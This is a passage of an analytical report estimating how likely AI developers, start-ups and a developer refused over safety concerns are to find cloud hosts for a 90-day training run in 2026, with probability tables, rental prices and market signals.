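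The input f needs a deadline, because an owner that is full today may have a free block in the spring. The estimates below allow six months from the start of the search to working chips. The input w should be the chance that an owner with a free block accepts. If that chance is 0.8, compared with 0.5 for owners in general, the illustrative answer rises from 52 to 70 percent.

### Ranges from the evidence

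The table moves one input at a time across the range that the evidence allows and leaves the others at their illustrative values.

| Input | Illustrative value | Plausible range | Chance of at least one host |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 10 | 6 to 17 | 35% to 71% |
| r | 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 52% to 61% |
| f | 0.2 | 0.02 to 0.25 | 7% to 60% |
| w | 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.9 | 7% to 74% |

The values of n and r come from the count of named owners, which found six with a cluster of 150,000 H100e and at least 17 with one of 10,000. Most of these owners rent to outsiders. The low value of f is a guess for the spring shortage, when half the providers SemiAnalysis asked had sold out completely. The high value assumes that about two blocks of 30,000 H100e come free in six months among eight owners, in line with the earlier estimate of three to six a year. The range for w is a judgement based on a few cases, none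 of which involved a dangerous training run.

Power data probably wouldn't give a better figure for f. Epoch AI says that large AI data centers typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, but it attributes the remaining 20 to 40 percent to idle time and maintenance. Most of that gap probably occurs inside blocks that somebody has already rented, so it is a poor measure of how much a newcomer could get.

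### When owners' answers move together

The formula treats each owner's answer as independent, but the events that change f and w the most affect nearly every owner at once.

A shortage lowers f for every owner at once. Suppose the market spends half its time in shortage, with f at 0.02 for every owner, and half in surplus, with f at 0.38. The average f is 0.2, but the chance of finding a host is 7 percent in the shortage and 76 percent in the surplus. Those chances average 41 percent, compared with 52 percent if f were always 0.2. The average isn't much use to a particular customer, which could find out which kind of market it is in by calling a few brokers. In March 2026, a provider's lack of room strongly suggested that its competitors had none either.

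Public knowledge of a danger also changes w for all owners at once. Suppose w is 0.9 if owners haven't heard of the danger or don't believe in it, and 0.1 if they believe in it, and that the two cases are equally likely. The chance of finding a host is then 74 percent in the first case and 13 percent in the second, or 44 percent on average. Additional owners also help less than the formula implies. With 40 owners instead of 10, the chance of at least one host would be 95 percent if owners decided independently, but only 71 percent if they shared the same beliefs.

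The export rule of November 2026 shows how much one event can change w. It gave providers in several countries the same reason to turn away Chinese developers in the same month. EconoTimes reports that Z.AI's GLM-5.5, expected in November, may not appear until 2027, and that the gap between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to a year or more. If providers had decided independently, both developers could probably have replaced the hosts they lost.

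The best correction is to calculate a separate answer for each state of the market or of opinion, then ask which state applies. The results below follow this method where the difference matters most.

| Customer | Likely hosts, spring 2026 | Likely hosts, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rich laboratory refused by a rival, 150,000 H100e | 1, from May (range 0–1) | 1 (range 0–2) |
| Start-up refused on credit, 10,000 H100e, able to prepay | 0 (range 0–1) | 2 or 3 (range 0–8) |
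| The same start-up, unable to prepay | 0 | 0 (range 0–1) |
| Developer publicly refused over danger, 30,000 H100e | 0 (range 0–1) | 0 to 2, with no best estimate |

### The rich laboratory

Suppose Google refuses a laboratory because its models compete with Google's. The laboratory can pay over a billion dollars for one run, and other owners have no dispute with it, so w is high for almost all of them. But it lacks an owner with 150,000 H100e to spare on a short contract.

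In *Meta Compute*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart (2026) write that they had never seen another lease as large as SpaceX's that either side could end on 90 days' notice. They explain that neoclouds can't offer one because their lenders want long contracts, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft could but see more valuable long-term uses for their chips. In July 2026 that left Oracle and Meta as the only companies that could realistically copy SpaceX.

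Meta would be a new kind of host, since it has kept its large sites for itself. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected it to sign a few hosting deals, probably starting with Anthropic, and noted that a 90-day clause would let Meta take the chips back if its own researchers needed them. Because these deals were only a forecast, this estimate includes only a small chance that Meta would host the run.

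With so few candidates, giving each owner its own probability is better than using averages. The chance of at least one host is then one minus the product of every owner's chance of not hosting. The figures in this table are judgements for the six months from December 2026.

| Owner | Rents and has a block free | Accepts | Is a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Oracle | 15% | 90% | 13.5% |
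| Meta | 15% | 80% | 12% |
| Amazon, Microsoft (each) | 5% | 70% | 3.5% |
| CoreWeave, Fluidstack, G42 (each) | 5% | 80% | 4% |

Together they give the laboratory a 66 percent chance of at least one host, and the expected number of hosts is 0.9. SpaceX accounts for half of that number. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that the company now makes more than half its money from these rentals and that Musk has pushed aside internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine. A company this dependent on rental income will look hard for more compute to rent out. The laboratory would still have to compete with Google, which Musk says wants more of SpaceX's capacity too. Kowalski (2026), in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, notes that Google's current contract lets it leave in 2027, so Musk's remark doesn't prove that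 the demand will last.

If SpaceX is the rival that refuses, the laboratory's chance falls to about 39 percent, even if Google is back on the list with the same odds as Amazon. OpenAI is close to that position. According to EconoTimes, Musk said in November that SpaceX's financial outlook assumes no future sales of computing capacity to OpenAI.

The laboratory would have found no host in March or April. SpaceX then leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May and agreed in June to supply Google by the end of September. A laboratory that started looking in March could have secured one of those blocks of capacity, but only by outbidding a company that paid more than $900 million a month. The late-November surplus hardly changes this estimate, since most of the chips it released seem to be in small lots.

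### The start-up

A start-up that needs 10,000 H100e could ask far more providers. At least 12 named owners rent out clusters of that size, and the true number is certainly higher. The calculation uses 25, with a plausible range of 12 to 50.

The start-up's credit affects all providers in the same way, so assigning each a middling w would be a mistake. If the start-up can pay for the whole rental in advance, most providers have few remaining concerns, and w might be 0.8. If it can't, w might be 0.05.

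| | Spring 2026 (f = 0.02) | December 2026 (f = 0.12) |
|---|---|---|
| Can prepay (w = 0.8) | 33% | 92% |
| Cannot prepay (w = 0.05) | 2% | 14% |

These are the chances of finding at least one host. The market improved a great deal for this customer between spring and December, but that helps a start-up without cash very little. In December, the start-up's expected number of hosts is 2.4 if it can prepay and 0.15 if it can't.

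The providers' lenders are part of the reason. SemiAnalysis wrote in July that most banks still barely understand the economics of AI clusters and rely on a tenant or guarantor with an investment-grade credit rating. Borrowing without one has become more expensive since then. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave pays about 7 percent a year on 96 percent of its debt because its customers have top ratings, while buyers of its ordinary bonds want 15 or 16 percent. Those bonds yielded about 10 percent in the figures Nishball and colleagues used in July.

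The extra interest alone wouldn't stop a deal, though. At the illustrative price of $30,000 per GPU, the start-up's 4,000 Blackwell GPUs cost $120 million. An additional 8.5 percentage points of interest on that sum comes to about $2.5 million over 90 days, compared with roughly $90 million in rent, and the provider could charge more to cover it. The provider can't easily price the risk that the start-up stops paying after a month and the next tenant pays half as much. A full prepayment removes that risk for the period it covers, which makes a 90-day rental on existing chips much easier to get than a new cluster.

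### The developer refused over danger

For an American developer that needs 30,000 H100e, the named hosts in December are the same nine owners as before, plus G42 if its site opened on time. Excluding Alibaba and the provider that refused leaves eight, counting G42, compared with seven in spring.

The calculation uses f = 0.25 for December and f = 0.07 for spring. The spring figure is half a block divided by seven owners, which allows for the possibility that SpaceX could have split Colossus 1 among several smaller tenants.

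| | Spring 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Owners ignore or disbelieve the warning (w = 0.9) | 37% | 87% |
| Owners believe it (w = 0.05) | 2% | 10% |

The values of w are assumptions about how strongly owners would react to the warning, and no evidence supports averaging the two rows. The developer probably has one or two hosts in December if most owners ignore the warning, and probably none if most take it seriously.

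One willing owner with room is enough to defeat the refusal. To keep the developer's chance below 10 percent in December, w must be at most about 5 percent, meaning that on average 19 owners in 20 must say no. In the spring, about four in five was enough, because so few owners had room. A shortage therefore makes a refusal much more likely to hold, and it would be wrong to credit the result to cloud companies' caution.

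The 50,000 H200s that Anthropic had decided to give up would have suited this developer in December. SpaceX's asking price was about $5 per GPU-hour, which Parekh puts 23 percent below the market price of $6.53. If the cluster consists only of H200s, it would also avoid the mixture of fast and slow chips that made Colossus 1 awkward for training. Whether the developer found a host could then depend on one company's view of the danger, and a probability averaged over eight owners would be a poor substitute for knowing that view.

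### What 90 days would cost

Ninety days is 2,160 hours, so the three runs use 324 million, 21.6 million and 64.8 million H100e-hours. These totals assume the developer pays only for the days it uses.

| Cluster | Spring 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 H100e | $0.8–2.0 billion | $1.3–1.6 billion |
| 10,000 H100e | $50–120 million | $65–110 million |
| 30,000 H100e | $150–400 million | $260–320 million |

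The low spring figures use March's one-year contract price of $2.35 per H100-hour. Short rentals cost more, and SemiAnalysis's H100 spot index was $2.82 that month. The high figures for the two larger clusters use Anthropic's first lease from SpaceX. At $1.25 billion a month, the lease cost at most $6.10 per H100e-hour if it covered only Colossus 1, and less once the additional chips at Colossus 2 are included. Live in the Future notes that SpaceX did not disclose the mix of chips, so the rate is approximate. The high figure for the start-up uses Amazon's spot market, where SemiAnalysis saw customers bidding $14 an hour for a B200. Nobody could have rented 4,000 B200s that way, so the $120 million figure applies that price to the whole run but does not reflect an actual offer.

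The December range for 150,000 H100e uses SpaceX's rate of $10 to $12 per Blackwell GPU-hour, or $4.00 to $4.80 per H100e-hour. In August, SemiAnalysis put the price of large blocks of capacity available soon at up to $50 billion per gigawatt per year. At that maximum, about 125 megawatts for 90 days would cost $1.5 billion, which is close to the SpaceX-based estimate. For the smaller clusters, the ranges also include H200s at $5 an hour and, for the start-up only, H100s at $2.95 an hour.

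The high end of the spring range is more believable for a large block. Five days after the Colossus 1 announcement, Cuofano (2026) estimated the lease at $3 billion to $4 billion a year, or roughly $1.60 to $2.10 per GPU-hour, which was close to ordinary contract prices at the time. SpaceX's filing nine days later showed $15 billion a year. Chips at Colossus 2 explain part of the difference, but an outsider who priced the block from published rental indexes would still have estimated far too low.

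Few providers will sell exactly 90 days. If the start-up has to rent for a year and pay in advance, it needs $236 million at July's price of $59,000 per GPU. A start-up that looks able to prepay might not be able to pay that much. A host that offers a 90-day cancellation right is good value for the laboratory, because the five-year alternative would commit it to about $10.5 billion at July's prices.

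### Which inputs move the answer most

The formula multiplies r, f and w, so halving any one of them has the same effect on the result. The most uncertain factors therefore matter most. The plausible range of w spans a factor of 18 and that of f a factor of more than 12, while r hardly varies.

Finding more owners would change the estimate little, at least for the largest clusters. The site data could easily have missed a host, but two more owners, each with the same 4 percent chance as CoreWeave, would raise the laboratory's chance only from 66 to 68 percent. A reliable answer from SpaceX about its plans for the next six months would improve the estimate much more.

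The deadline matters more. If large blocks become available at a steady rate and the laboratory can wait only one month, its chance drops from 66 percent to about 16 percent. A developer that can accept a longer run on 30,000 H100e would have twice as many named owners to ask.

### Signs that an estimate is out of date

The count of owners should be repeated at least twice a year, because Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A first large lease by Meta would justify an immediate update, because it would give the laboratory a second host with short terms. Anthropic's departure from SpaceX in mid-2027, if it happens, would also justify one. The February 2027 deadline for providers that serve Chinese companies could change both f and w across Southeast Asia.

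f needs to be checked separately for small and large blocks. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes the hourly prices that SemiAnalysis publishes for three kinds of GPU, which should show fairly soon when the market for small blocks turns. In the on-demand market, SemiAnalysis considers the share of chips in use a better guide than the price. For large blocks, the best evidence is a new contract, a lapsed one, or a quote from a provider.

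AI developers' earnings from the chips they rent are a more distant warning sign. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) describes how GPU rents rose in 2026 while the price of tokens, the units of text by which developers bill for their models, collapsed. AI use has surged, but customers' spending on it has slowed, most of all among the companies that use it most.

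SemiAnalysis calculated in August that OpenAI and Anthropic could earn over $100 billion a year from a gigawatt of GB300s, twice the highest rent. Anthropic's token prices have fallen 49 percent since late August, according to Parekh. If each chip still produced the same number of tokens, annual revenue would now be about $51 billion per gigawatt, barely above that rent. Better software has probably raised output per chip, so the margin should be wider than this. But if the margin disappears, the largest tenants will start returning chips to their owners, and f will rise for every owner at about the same time. The estimate for the laboratory would need replacing first, because those tenants hold most of the blocks that are large enough.
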